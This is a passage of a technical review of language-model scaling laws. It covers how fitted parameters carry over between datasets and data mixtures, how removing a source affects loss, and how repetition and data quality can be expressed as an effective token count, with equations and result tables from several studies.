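Despite these results, the recipe may still change the law's five fitted parameters. A better optimizer can lower both losses, which moves a model along the curve relating them without moving the curve itself. This is consistent with the large effect that Porian and colleagues' recipe changes had on the best model size. The experiments also compare the same model on two texts, so they test the train-to-test relation, whereas a team converting a law would use the train-to-train relation. The models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained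 themselves had at most 420 million parameters.

### Gaps between groups of text

Held and colleagues approached the question from the evaluation side. Their relative scaling laws describe how the ratio between a group's loss and a baseline loss changes with compute C:

L_group/L_baseline = γ·C^Δ

Here γ sets the initial ratio, and Δ is the baseline's exponent minus the group's. If the group starts behind, a negative Δ means it is catching up and a positive Δ means it is falling further behind. Held and colleagues interpret Δ only when its sign is statistically significant.

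The gap between humanities and science questions narrowed on all three training datasets, but least on filtered web data, where it shrank from 21% to 12%. Although some varieties of English fell behind American English, Canadian English gained 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points on it per tenfold increase in compute, and the gap for Singaporean English hardly changed. Some rankings reversed as compute increased. For example, models trained on openly licensed text did worse on Singaporean than on Nigerian English below about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, but better above it.

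This law is a special case of the train-to-test relation. Eliminating compute from the two power laws gives L_group = K·L_baseline^κ, where κ is the ratio of the group's exponent to the baseline's. This equation is the shifted power law with both floors set to zero. Real text has a floor, so Δ can be misleading. Suppose two texts have irreducible losses of 1.0 and 1.2 nats and the same reducible loss. As the reducible loss falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the ratio of the second text's total loss to the first's rises from 1.13 to 1.18. The second text appears to fall behind, but the model learns both at the same rate and the gap stays at 0.2 nats. The ratio of reducible losses is more informative for deciding whether to reuse α and β.

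### The transfer gap

A team that has little target data often pretrains on general text and then fine-tunes, meaning it continues training on the target data. For this case, Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fitted

L(p, f) = (A·p^−α + G)·f^−β + E

where p is the number of pretraining steps and f the number of fine-tuning examples. The symbols A, α and β have different meanings here than in the Chinchilla law. G is the transfer gap, the part of the loss that unlimited pretraining can't remove and only target data can reduce. With unlimited pretraining and no fine-tuning, the loss would be G + E. G is therefore close to the difference between two floors in the train-to-test relation, one for a model trained on the general text and one for a model trained on the target text.

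Barnett fine-tuned checkpoints of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters in 750 runs, 150 for each of five datasets.

| Target data | Transfer gap (G) | Fine-tuning exponent (β) | Irreducible loss (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 0.06 | 1.76 |
| Cat genome | 0.55 | 0.23 | 2.68 |
| Enron emails | 0.60 | 0.16 | 1.37 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 0.13 | 1.37 |
| Invented biographies | 2.57 | 0.12 | 0.54 |

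With 1,000 examples, the gap would still add about 1.1 nats to the loss for the invented biographies and 0.11 for the mathematics papers. The pretraining exponent varied much less, from 0.61 to 0.76. This fits the six-dataset comparison, where the exponents were more stable than the floors.

G is only a rough measure of how different two datasets are. The genome has a smaller gap than the emails, although the emails were in Pythia's pretraining data and the genome is not language. Barnett attributes the genome's small gap to it having little structure for a model to learn. The law also has no term for model size, so G can't simply be added to a Chinchilla forecast for a larger model. Barnett expects that the gap may shrink as models grow.

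### What a conversion costs compared with a new fit

A conversion has three unknown numbers, E₁, K and κ, so it needs at least three runs on the new data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used eight. Conversion reduces the number of training runs only if the team already has a well-fitted law from an older dataset, with matching model sizes, token counts and training recipe.

*Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) offers a method that may predict how a scaling law changes between datasets from properties of the data. It reports that a transformation that preserves all the information in the data also preserves the scaling law, while one that loses information changes the law predictably. The method recovered data exponents to within 3% and was also used to predict scaling on electronic health records from laws fitted to general text. It applies only if such a transformation approximates the difference between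 the datasets, which is hard to establish for an arbitrary selection of web pages.

Newer methods also need much less compute for a fresh fit. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses the training runs one at a time. It keeps several plausible fits and picks the run that should most reduce the uncertainty about large models relative to the compute it uses. On the Farseer runs, this method reached an R² of 0.93 on the held-out large models with 10% of the compute. Random selection reached 0.79, and a fit to all the runs reached 0.91. Using fewer runs can work better than using all of them because the formula is only approximate, and many small runs can pull the fit away from the large-scale trend. The method is less reliable when the formula is badly wrong.

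*Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (Jha, Onuţu and colleagues, 2026) also reduces the compute needed to tune the learning rate and batch size. It uses a statistical model to choose promising settings and predict the losses of untrained runs. On the OpenEuroLLM runs, its forecast at 10²⁵ FLOP differed from the full fit's by 1.1% on average with 1% of the compute, and by 0.2% with 5%. For a loss of 2 nats, these differences are 0.022 and 0.004 nats. The paper fits a law in compute alone, with three parameters instead of the Chinchilla law's five, and simulates the selection of settings on existing runs.

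A third way to save compute is to use more of each run. *Universal scaling law* (2026) reports that the loss curves of models of different sizes collapse onto a single curve after rescaling. A checkpoint from the second half of training can therefore help estimate the final loss, even though the learning rate is still high at that point. On Dolma 1.7, the fitted curves differed from the measured values by 0.3% to 1.3% on average, depending on the validation text. The paper applies the same analysis to 24 other pretraining datasets.

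Eight runs out of 88 is 9%, so a conversion and a well-chosen fresh fit take broadly similar amounts of compute, although the saving depends on which runs a team picks. The main difference is that a conversion relies on the assumption that the best division of compute between parameters and tokens is the same as for the old dataset, so it can't reveal a change. For text similar to the original, such as another selection of web pages, that assumption is reasonable in exchange for a more stable fit. For code, mathematics or data that isn't text, a fresh fit with varied ratios of tokens to parameters is safer if the team also has to choose the model size.

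## Which numbers can be shared across mixtures of sources?

Most training collections combine several sources, such as web pages, code and books. With k sources, the mixture weights h₁, …, h_k give the share of training tokens from each source and add up to 1. A subset made of whole sources is a mixture in which the dropped sources have weight zero.

For any one mixture h, the loss on a chosen evaluation text should follow a Chinchilla law with its own five numbers:

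L(N, D, h) = E(h) + A(h)/N^α(h) + B(h)/D^β(h)

Fitting all five parameters separately for every mixture would take far too much compute. Even if weights are limited to multiples of 10%, there are 8,008 ways to mix seven sources, and each would need its own training runs. A law that covers all mixtures therefore has to share some of the parameters across them.

### The additive law and the joint law

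*Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, by Shukor, Bethune and colleagues at Apple, proposes two such laws. In the additive law, the mixture changes only the irreducible loss:

L = E + 1/(C₁h₁^γ₁ + … + C_k h_k^γ_k) + A/N^α + B/D^β

C_i measures how much source i helps with the evaluation text, and γ_i determines how quickly that help levels off as the weight rises. The law has 5 + 2k fitted numbers, or 19 for seven sources, and each evaluation text needs a separate fit.

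The joint law keeps the same mixture term and also lets the coefficients vary:

A(h) = (u₁h₁ + … + u_k h_k)^p and B(h) = (v₁h₁ + … + v_k h_k)^q

This makes 5 + 4k numbers, or 33 for seven sources. Only α and β are the same for all mixtures. (The weights here belong to the training text, unlike those in the earlier averaging result, which concerned the parts of an evaluation set.)

Under the additive law, the best mixture is the same at every scale. The slope of the loss with respect to one weight is

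∂L/∂h_i = −C_iγ_i h_i^(γ_i − 1) / (C₁h₁^γ₁ + … + C_k h_k^γ_k)²

which contains neither N nor D. Under the joint law, the slope has two more terms, (∂A/∂h_i)/N^α and (∂B/∂h_i)/D^β. Both shrink as the model and its training data grow, so the best weights shift.

For example, suppose mixture P has an irreducible loss 0.02 nats lower than mixture Q but a 10% higher B. If Q has the refitted Chinchilla values of B and β, Q has the lower loss up to about 97 billion tokens, after which P does. Under the additive law, both mixtures have the same B, so this reversal cannot happen.

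### How well small runs predicted larger ones

Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 4 billion to 46 billion tokens from the seven sources of SlimPajama. They used 20 to 60 mixtures at each model size. They then predicted the losses of 3-billion-parameter models trained on up to 100 billion tokens with four new mixtures. The table gives the average error relative to the measured loss.

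| Evaluation text | Additive law | Joint law |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 2.09% | 1.62% |
| Books | 0.80% | 1.19% |
| C4 | 0.31% | 0.34% |
| GitHub | 1.17% | 2.51% |
| Common Crawl | 0.58% | 0.90% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.36% | 0.47% |
| Wikipedia | 4.45% | 2.09% |
| Average | 1.39% | 1.30% |

The joint law did worse than the additive law on five of the seven sources, and its average error is lower only because it did much better on Wikipedia. Its advantage was clearer on four sources from the Pile, where its average error for a 1.3-billion-parameter model was 0.90%, compared with 1.26% for the additive law. Both laws are accurate enough to tell good mixtures from poor ones, but a 1.3% error on a loss of 2 nats is still 0.026 nats.

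Shukor and colleagues also tried letting α and β depend on the mixture. This lowered the average error from 1.30% to 1.21% on SlimPajama but raised it from 0.58% to 0.60% for models of images and text. Sharing the exponents across mixtures therefore had little effect on the error. However, every mixture in the fits contained every source, so the mixtures were much more alike than the sources.

About 10 mixtures were enough to fit the laws for three or four sources, and about 20 were enough for six or eight. The main text experiment used far more mixtures. Its small runs took 2.5 × 10²² FLOP in total, four times the compute of the largest model they were used to predict.

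As a practical test, the team trained models with 7 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens. One used the mixture that minimised the predicted loss on OpenHermes, a small high-quality dataset that was not among the sources. This model scored 37% on MMLU. The model trained on equal proportions of the sources scored 30%, and the one trained on SlimPajama's own proportions scored 25%, the score expected from guessing. The differences were small on most other tests.

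### Fitting scale and mixture separately

An earlier design shares almost nothing between mixtures. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, start from a formula for a single model size and training length:

L = c + s·exp(t₁h₁ + … + t_k h_k)

A negative t_j means that source j helps with the evaluation text. To reach larger scales, they combine this formula with separate power laws:

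1. Train models of four sizes, from 70 million to 410 million parameters, on 20 mixtures for 30 billion tokens each.
2. For each mixture and model size, fit a curve in training length and extrapolate it to 100 billion tokens.
3. For each mixture, fit a curve in model size to those extrapolated losses and extend it to 1 billion parameters.
4. Fit the mixing formula to the 20 predicted losses and find the best weights.

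This takes 80 fits in training length and 20 in model size. Ye and colleagues chose it because they found that fitting the whole Chinchilla law at once was unstable. Every mixture can have its own exponents, but errors build up from one stage of fitting to the next, and the predicted losses came out somewhat too low. Still, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the recommended mixture matched the final loss of one trained on the default mixture after 73% of the training steps.

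Their runs also give some evidence on whether the best mixture depends on scale. At most 10 of the 20 mixtures kept the same order relative to one another across model sizes, and at most 11 did across training lengths. Some mixtures with nearly equal losses may have swapped places because of noise. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) found more stable rankings. They trained small models and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures, and the rank correlation between the two was above 0.89 when the small models had at least 15 million parameters, but only 0.73 when they had 1 million. The additive law, in which the best mixture doesn't change with scale, is therefore a reasonable approximation for finding a good mixture, but not for choosing between two with similar losses.

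Researchers have also not settled which formula best describes the weights. Shukor and colleagues fitted 25 mixtures at a single scale and predicted 59 others, with errors of 0.12% to 0.19% for the additive law and 0.21% to 0.44% for the exponential formula. But Chen and colleagues got their best overall benchmark results with a version of the exponential formula. They found that the ranking of formulas depends on the number of trial runs, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed.

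### Adding a mixture ratio for continued pretraining

Developers often adapt a finished model to a subject by training it further on a mixture of general and specialised text. For this case, Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, added a single ratio to the Chinchilla formula:

L(N, D, r) = E + A/N^α + B·r^η/D^β + C/(r + ε)^γ

Here r is the share of training text that comes from the same source as the evaluation text, and ε is a small fitted number that keeps the last term finite when r is zero. For a fixed r, the formula is a Chinchilla law with irreducible loss E + C/(r + ε)^γ and data coefficient B·r^η. All mixtures share A, α and β. The fit requires η to be above 1, so extra tokens lower the loss more when a larger share of them is relevant.

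Que and colleagues trained models of 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters on six subjects, with nine shares of specialised text from 0 to 1. When they fitted the law to two model sizes and predicted the third, the average R² was 0.97 for general text and 0.95 for specialised text. They also used the law to find the largest share of chemistry text that would raise the loss on general text by no more than 3%. The result was 92.4%, with a predicted loss on general text of 2.946 and a measured loss of 2.945.

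They also tested whether a new subject could reuse everything except E, estimating the shift in E from the loss early in training on that subject. R² on the specialised text was 0.99 when all six subjects were in the fit and 0.86 when two were held out. The drop suggests that different subjects need more than a new E, though part of it may come from a poor estimate of the shift.

### An explanation based on limited capacity

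These laws are empirical and don't explain why one source's weight affects the loss on another. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, derive an explanation from the skills theory of scaling. They assume that all sources share common skills, such as basic grammar, while each has its own rare skills. A model of limited size can't learn all the rare skills, so the sources compete for its capacity.

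Suppose the model devotes capacity x_i to the rare skills of source i. Leaving the others unlearned adds a loss of c_i/x_i^b_i. Training on the mixture divides the capacity so as to minimise the weighted sum of these losses,

h₁c₁/x₁^b₁ + … + h_k c_k/x_k^b_k

with the total capacity fixed by N. The loss on source i is then

L_i = E_i + c_i/x_i^b_i + A_i/(D·h_i)^a_i

The last term is noise from having seen only D·h_i tokens of that source.

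If two sources have the same c and an exponent b of 0.35, each gets half the capacity when their weights are equal. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the source with the smaller weight gets about 16%. Its finite-size term is then 48% larger than with equal weights, and the other source's term is 16% smaller.

The noise term explains why Shukor and colleagues' fits imply that the best mixture to train on usually differs from the mixture on which the developer wants low loss. If sources only competed for capacity, the two mixtures would be identical, because training already minimises the loss weighted by the training mixture. With noise included, the best mixture gives extra weight to sources that are harder to learn.

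Dai and Zheng compared the formulas on 64 one-billion-parameter models, each trained on a different mixture of 17 sources from the Pile. On held-out mixtures, the average error was 1.53% for their law, 2.21% for the additive law and 6.99% for the exponential formula. For 17 sources, their law has 85 fitted numbers in total and the additive law has 595. The additive law is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it has so many numbers to fit from at most 64 mixtures. It may do better with fewer sources or more runs.

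They also fitted their law to models with 122 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, and used it to choose a mixture of seven sources for 1 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens, about 25 times the compute. That mixture did better than the best small-scale mixture, which is evidence that the best weights change with scale. It tied with the mixture from Shukor and colleagues' additive law, but that law had been fitted to much larger runs, including some near the target scale.

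The two laws are nearly opposite in which numbers mixtures can share. Only the irreducible loss depends on the mixture in the additive law, whereas in Dai and Zheng's law the other two terms depend on it and the irreducible loss is shared. Hamidieh and colleagues make only the finite-data term depend on the mixture, and they include in that term the effects of sources that help or hinder each other.

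A simple bound supports Dai and Zheng on the irreducible loss. If each document comes from one source, an ideal predictor of the mixture gives a document from source i at least h_i times the probability that an ideal predictor of that source would. The extra loss is therefore at most −ln h_i nats for the whole document. For a source with a weight of 1%, that is 4.6 nats, or less than 0.005 nats per token in a 1,000-token document. If the fitted E varies by more than this between mixtures, it must include some effect of limited model size and data, at least when the evaluation text is one of the sources. Such a fit of the additive law can still predict well within the range of its runs, but its E isn't the entropy of the text.

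*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) also models how capacity is divided between kinds of text. It reports that the capacity devoted to each kind doesn't grow in proportion to model size, and that a law that includes this interaction between size and mixture predicts loss more accurately than laws that treat the two separately.

### Removing a source completely

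The bound grows without limit as h_i approaches zero. A model can learn to recognise and predict a source from a small amount of its data, but with none it depends entirely on what it learns from other sources. A law fitted only to mixtures that contain a source may therefore mispredict the loss when that source is removed.

The additive and exponential formulas differ most when a source has zero weight. Suppose the additive law's mixture term is 1/(1 + 5√h), where h is the weight of one source and the 1 represents the contribution of all the others. The exponential formula 0.204 + 0.315·exp(−5.37h) matches this term at weights of 10%, 25% and 40%, and stays within 0.004 nats of it between those weights.

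| Weight of the source | Additive form (nats) | Exponential form (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 25% | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| 10% | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| 5% | 0.472 | 0.444 |
| 1% | 0.667 | 0.502 |
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.518 |

No realistic number of runs at weights of 10% or more could distinguish the two forms, but the losses they predict when the source is removed differ by 0.48 nats.

Shukor and colleagues kept every weight in their fits above a minimum, such as 0.1, so they didn't test removing a source entirely. For the OpenHermes mixture, their law gave Wikipedia a weight of zero, which they raised to 1%. Their fits also predict that a developer who cares about only one source should train almost entirely on that source, but this extrapolates to weights near 1.

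Dai and Zheng's law can't describe removing a source, because its noise term becomes infinite when h_i is zero. They left those cases out when they fitted it. Ye and colleagues had rejected power laws in the weights because real losses stay finite when a source is missing.

Ye and colleagues did include zero weights. Their test with three sources used 32 mixtures with weights in steps of one eighth. Only 21 such mixtures contain all three sources, so at least 11 of the 32 lacked one or two. On eight randomly chosen held-out mixtures, the formula's average errors were 0.037 nats for GitHub and less than 0.01 for books and web pages. These averages aren't broken down by whether a source was missing, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the formula works when a source is removed.

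Que and colleagues trained with mixture ratios r of exactly 0 and 1, and found that their law fails when r is near 0. At r = 0 its finite-data term vanishes, so the law predicts that further training leaves the loss unchanged. But when general text made up 5% or less of the mixture, the general loss rose as training went on. In the chemistry example, cutting general text from 10% to 6% of the mixture raised the general loss from 2.91 to 2.98, and cutting it from 6% to zero raised the loss to 3.47. Removing that last 6% improved the chemistry loss by less than 0.005. Much of the rise to 3.47 is probably forgetting, because the model had already learned general text. A model trained from scratch has nothing to forget, so removing general text could affect it less.

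*LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) reports the most systematic test of removing sources. It divides a corpus of 200 billion tokens into 288 sources by topic and format. In its trial mixtures, nearly every source is either absent or at its maximum weight, which is set so that no text would repeat in the planned final run of 32 billion tokens. Each mixture therefore consists of whole sources that make up about a sixth of the corpus. The paper fits a formula that is linear in the weights. A fit to models with 30 million parameters ranked the results of models with 60 million and 100 million parameters with a correlation of at least 0.95. A fit to mixtures close to the corpus's natural proportions reached at most 0.42, partly because those mixtures differed too little in their results.

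This is good evidence that small runs can rank subsets made of whole sources. It doesn't show that the numbers in a loss law carry over, because the linear formula has no N or D and Baniecki and colleagues fitted it to the loss on benchmark answers. The sources were also small and numerous, so related ones could often replace whatever was missing. Removing all the code from a collection is a bigger change, and in Hamidieh and colleagues' comparison of versions of Dolma, it was associated with a much lower data exponent, which neither the additive nor the joint law allows.

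| Study | Did the fit include zero weights? | Prediction when a source's weight is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues | No | Finite, but an extrapolation |
| Ye and colleagues | Yes | Finite |
| Que and colleagues | Yes | Finite, but poor near zero |
| Dai and Zheng | No | Infinite loss on that source |
| Baniecki and colleagues | Yes, by design | Finite, for one scale only |

Developers who drop a source have to decide how to reweight the rest. Chen and colleagues kept the unaffected sources in their old proportions to each other and recalculated only the other weights. Over five rounds of changes to a collection, this achieved 95% of the improvement from recalculating everything, with 74% fewer trial runs. It works best when the changed and unaffected sources matter for different tasks. If the remaining sources are small, training may have to repeat their text. *Scaling Laws for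 Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that a law which treats all tokens as interchangeable fails completely when text is repeated.

To forecast the loss after removing a source, a team should include in the fit some small runs trained without that source, at two or more model sizes and token counts. These runs show whether removing the source shifts the loss by a constant, as the additive law assumes, or by an amount that changes with scale. A few more runs with the source at 1% to 5% of the mixture would show how sharply the loss rises as the source's share approaches zero, and whether keeping a little of it would avoid most of the increase.

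## Can quality and repetition be expressed as an effective number of tokens?

A team that keeps only part of a collection may have too little text for a single pass, and the text may be better or worse than the original. A forecast could keep all five numbers and let a single effective token count, D_eff, account for both the repetition and the difference in quality:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_eff^β

D_eff is the number of fresh tokens of the original quality that would lower the loss as much as the tokens actually used. This assumes that changing the data affects only the finite-data term, not E, A or α, and that the value of a token doesn't depend on model size.

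### Counting repeated tokens

The best-known formula for repetition comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, first released in 2023. They trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, many of them repeated. With U unique tokens and R further epochs after the first, the effective count is

D_eff = U·[1 + R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

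The constant R\* sets how fast repeated text loses its value. After R extra epochs, one more token of the same text is worth e^(−R/R\*) fresh tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated R\* at about 15. Four epochs (R = 3) then count as 1 + 15·(1 − e^(−0.2)) ≈ 3.7 epochs of fresh text.

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), which uses the formula to compare two kinds of language model, points out that D_eff has a ceiling. It can't exceed (1 + R\*)·U, or 16 epochs' worth when R\* is 15, however many times a model repeats the text. For the same R\*, a repeated token is worth half as much as a fresh one after about 10 extra epochs and 37% as much at R = R\*, so R\* is not a half-life, although the paper calls it one.

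Repeating the data a few times barely raises the loss. With Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted values, four epochs of 100 billion tokens give a loss 0.003 nats higher than 400 billion fresh tokens. For 16 epochs, the difference is 0.012 nats. This agrees with Muennighoff and colleagues' finding that training for up to four epochs is nearly as good as training on the same amount of new text.

The value of R\* depends heavily on how the models are trained. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues estimated it at 7.8 for models trained on FineWeb web pages and 7.5 for models trained on FineWeb-Edu. With ten times the weight decay, the FineWeb estimate rose to 14. They obtained 24 from 158 of Muennighoff and colleagues' runs.

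### Borrowed numbers that distorted the advice

Muennighoff and colleagues also reused a fitted loss law. They took its five parameters from a fit to DeepMind's IsoFLOP runs on C4 and applied them to their own C4 runs, which differed in tokenizer, preprocessing and training code.

Lovelace and colleagues tested the borrowed parameters on the 29 runs without repeated text, where the plain Chinchilla law should work well. The law explained 71% of the variation in loss with the borrowed parameters and 99% after a refit. The borrowed parameters had α equal to β, but this restriction did not cause the poorer fit, because a refit with the same restriction did just as well as one without it.

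The poor base law affected the rest of the analysis. Muennighoff and colleagues had added an effective parameter count, which discounts parameters beyond the compute-optimal size for U tokens just as repeated text is discounted. With the borrowed numbers, the constant for this discount was 5.3, so no model could count as more than 6.3 times the optimal size. After the refit, the constant was 3,294, which nearly removes the discount.

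Refitting also reversed the advice for 25 billion unique tokens. The original analysis recommended smaller models and more epochs than the plain Chinchilla law, while the refitted version recommended larger models. An error in the reused numbers had looked like an effect of repetition, even though both groups had trained on C4.

### Overfitting and model size

Under the 2023 formula, D_eff always rises with more epochs, so the formula can't describe overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training text that don't help it predict new text. Lovelace and colleagues studied overfitting with models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, using 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens and up to 16 epochs. They fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-epoch runs, used it to predict the loss of the other runs as if every repeated token were new, and measured how far the actual loss exceeded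 the prediction.

The excess was larger for larger models and smaller datasets. Their simplest law describes it with one new number, P:

L = E + A/N^α + B/[U·(1 + R)]^β + P·R·N/U

In this law repeated text still reduces the finite-data term, but each repeat also adds a penalty in proportion to the number of parameters per unique token. A more flexible version, with four new numbers, puts the penalty on FineWeb at

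3.27 × 10⁻⁷ · R^1.675 · N^1.345 / U^0.855

Since the exponent of R is above 1, each extra epoch adds more to the penalty than the last. For a model with 250 million parameters trained for eight epochs on 200 million unique tokens, the penalty is 0.135 nats. The one-number version gives 0.20 nats, so it is only a rough approximation in this case.

We can convert this law into effective tokens by finding how many epochs' worth of fresh text would give the same loss. The table shows the results for 200 million unique tokens. The last three columns differ, so the effective count doesn't depend only on the data.

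| Actual epochs | 2023 formula, R\* = 7.75 | 50 million parameters | 250 million parameters | 500 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 7.6 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

For the largest of these models, training for 16 epochs is worse than training for one. SoftQ, the law Xu and colleagues fitted to repeated text, also lets the value of data depend on model size.

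On the FineWeb runs with repeated text, the effective count explained 58% of the variation in loss, the one-number penalty 95% and the four-number penalty 99%. These figures are for runs used to fit the laws. For a harder test, Lovelace and colleagues used each law to predict the best model size and number of epochs, then trained models with those settings. The table shows their results, converted to nats.

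| Unique tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Repeats counted as fresh | Effective tokens and parameters | Overfitting penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.23 (280 million parameters, 12 epochs) | 3.17 (500 million, 7 epochs) | 3.13 (700 million, 5 epochs) |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 2.94 (390 million, 8 epochs) | 2.93 (550 million, 6 epochs) | 2.92 (700 million, 5 epochs) |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 3.02 (700 million, 10 epochs) | 2.96 (950 million, 7 epochs) | 2.88 (2.2 billion, 3 epochs) |

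With 500 million unique tokens, doubling the compute increased the loss for a team following either of the older laws. The penalty law did best in all three cases, although the differences in the middle row are small. It recommended a 2.2-billion-parameter model, about twice the size of the largest model used to fit it.

Effective tokens fit the results of repeated runs much better when the training recipe limits overfitting. With the stronger weight decay, P fell by about 70%, and the 2023 formula explained 95% of the variation in the repeated runs. But this recipe also raised the fitted E from 1.84 to 2.05 nats on the same text, so it gave a higher loss when fresh text was plentiful.

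### Separating unique tokens from tokens seen

In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu give repetition its own variable. D is the number of unique tokens, T is the total number processed, and the loss is

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss from guessing uniformly, the logarithm of the vocabulary size. When h is small, L is close to E + (L₀ − E)·h, and the first two terms of h correspond to Chinchilla's, with T in place of D. The third term accounts for overfitting and grows with model size. As h grows, the loss approaches L₀ instead of rising without limit, which avoids the impossible losses that the Chinchilla formula gives for very small datasets.

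The overfitting term doesn't depend on T because Bryant and Liu recorded the lowest validation loss at any point in each run. Lovelace and colleagues recorded the loss at the end, which includes any increase from overfitting. This may explain why the two laws differ so much in how overfitting depends on model size. Ten times as many parameters raise the overfitting term by only 8% in Bryant and Liu's fit to small models trained on TinyStories, but 22-fold in the four-number FineWeb penalty. A team that stops training at the best checkpoint may therefore find the 2023 formula more accurate than the table of effective epochs suggests.

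Bryant and Liu also fitted several laws to some of Muennighoff and colleagues' runs and used them to predict the loss of the remaining runs. The errors below are root-mean-square errors in the logarithm of the loss, so 0.06 is an error of about 6% in the loss.

| Runs left out of the fit | Chinchilla | Effective tokens and parameters | Bryant and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the most compute | 0.093 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
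| Those with the most unique text | 0.109 | 0.069 | 0.046 |

Bryant and Liu's law had the lowest error in 16 of 18 such tests across nine collections of runs, some of which used images or physical simulations instead of text. One exception was the TinyStories runs that used the most compute, where its error was 0.183 and the effective-token law's was 0.079. Even the better results leave a lot of uncertainty, since a 6% error on a loss of 3 nats is 0.18 nats. Bryant and Liu also say that each fit applies only to one training distribution and one recipe.

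### A multiplier for quality

In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman add a quality parameter, Q, which is 1 for clean data and approaches 0 as quality falls:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β·Q^γ)

Because D^β·Q^γ = (D·Q^(γ/β))^β, this is the Chinchilla law with an effective count of

D_eff = D·Q^(γ/β)

They offer two ways to measure Q. The simpler is one minus the share of corrupted data. The other is Q = e^(−Δ), where Δ is a weighted sum of measured defects, such as noise, repetition or poor coverage of a subject. For real text, they suggest choosing a trusted sample to represent Q = 1 and scoring everything else against it. The relative weights of the defects are a matter of judgement, but their overall scale doesn't matter, because doubling every weight squares Q and halves the fitted γ.

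The experiments used artificially corrupted data, so the share of damaged data was known. The language-modelling test used C4 text, with half the tokens in some samples replaced by random ones. The translation test used sentence pairs, with half the tokens in some pairs replaced by padding, which carries no information. The share of damaged samples ranged from 0% to 50%, so Q ranged from 1 to 0.5. Each test used three dataset sizes, seven levels of quality and three repeats, for 63 runs.

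| Task | β | γ | γ/β | Effective share of tokens when Q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.250 | 0.173 | 0.69 | 62% |
| Language modelling | 0.396 | 0.401 | 1.01 | 50% |

The effective number of tokens depends on quality through the exponent γ/β, which is almost exactly 1 for language modelling. A damaged sample was therefore worth about nothing, although half its tokens were intact. This is close to Subramanyam and colleagues' theoretical result for simple measurement noise, in which the effective number of samples is proportional to Q. They conclude from the low values of γ that the effective amount of data falls more slowly than quality. That is true for translation, where damaged pairs kept some of their value, but not for language modelling.

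They also conclude that E and the finite-size term don't change with quality, but their results for the largest dataset suggest otherwise. The table gives the extra loss from lowering Q from 1 to 0.5 in the language-modelling test, averaged over the three repeats. The last column shows the effective share of tokens that each measured loss increase implies.

| Training tokens | Measured extra loss (nats) | Predicted extra loss (nats) | Implied effective share |
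|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.298 | 0.310 | 51% |
| 1 billion | 0.129 | 0.125 | 49% |
| 10 billion | 0.087 | 0.050 | 33% |

The law predicts that ten times as much text removes 60% of the disadvantage, but the measured disadvantage fell by only a third from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens. This would happen if part of the damage were permanent, as with a higher E, or if noise lowered β. The model may also have used some of its limited capacity to predict corrupted text. Subramanyam and colleagues trained only one model size for each task, so their results can't separate a change in E from a change in A or α.

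Fitting the same models' losses on other text raised the constant from 3.44 to 4.54 nats and lowered γ/β to 0.86, while β barely changed. The effective share at Q = 0.5 would then be 55% instead of 50%, so the value of a damaged sample depends partly on the evaluation text. Random token swaps also poorly imitate the flaws of most web text, which can be grammatical but repetitive, dull or wrong.

### Choosing a filter when good data runs out

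A stricter quality filter keeps better data but less of it, so a long training run must repeat that data more often. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues studied this trade-off with models that learn to match images to captions. They ranked 128 million image-caption pairs by a quality score, split the top 40% into four pools of about 12.8 million pairs each, and trained models on each pool for up to ten epochs.

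Instead of reducing the number of tokens, they reduced the exponent. For n samples seen once, the error is

y = a·n^b + d

where b is negative and further from zero for better data. It was about −0.18 for the best pool and −0.10 for the worst. At those values, doubling the number of samples removes 12% of the reducible error for the best pool and 7% for the worst. In the k-th epoch, the exponent becomes

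b_k = b·(1/2)^((k−1)/τ)

so τ is the number of repeats after which it halves. The pools had different values of τ as well as b, and forcing them to share one τ made the fit much worse.

Goyal and colleagues predict the error for a combination of p equal pools by averaging the pools' exponents in each epoch and making every half-life p times as long. The half-lives are longer because these models compare each image with the captions of other samples during training, so a larger collection provides more new comparisons. The predictions agreed well with the measured errors of models trained on combinations, although the fit had not used any combinations.

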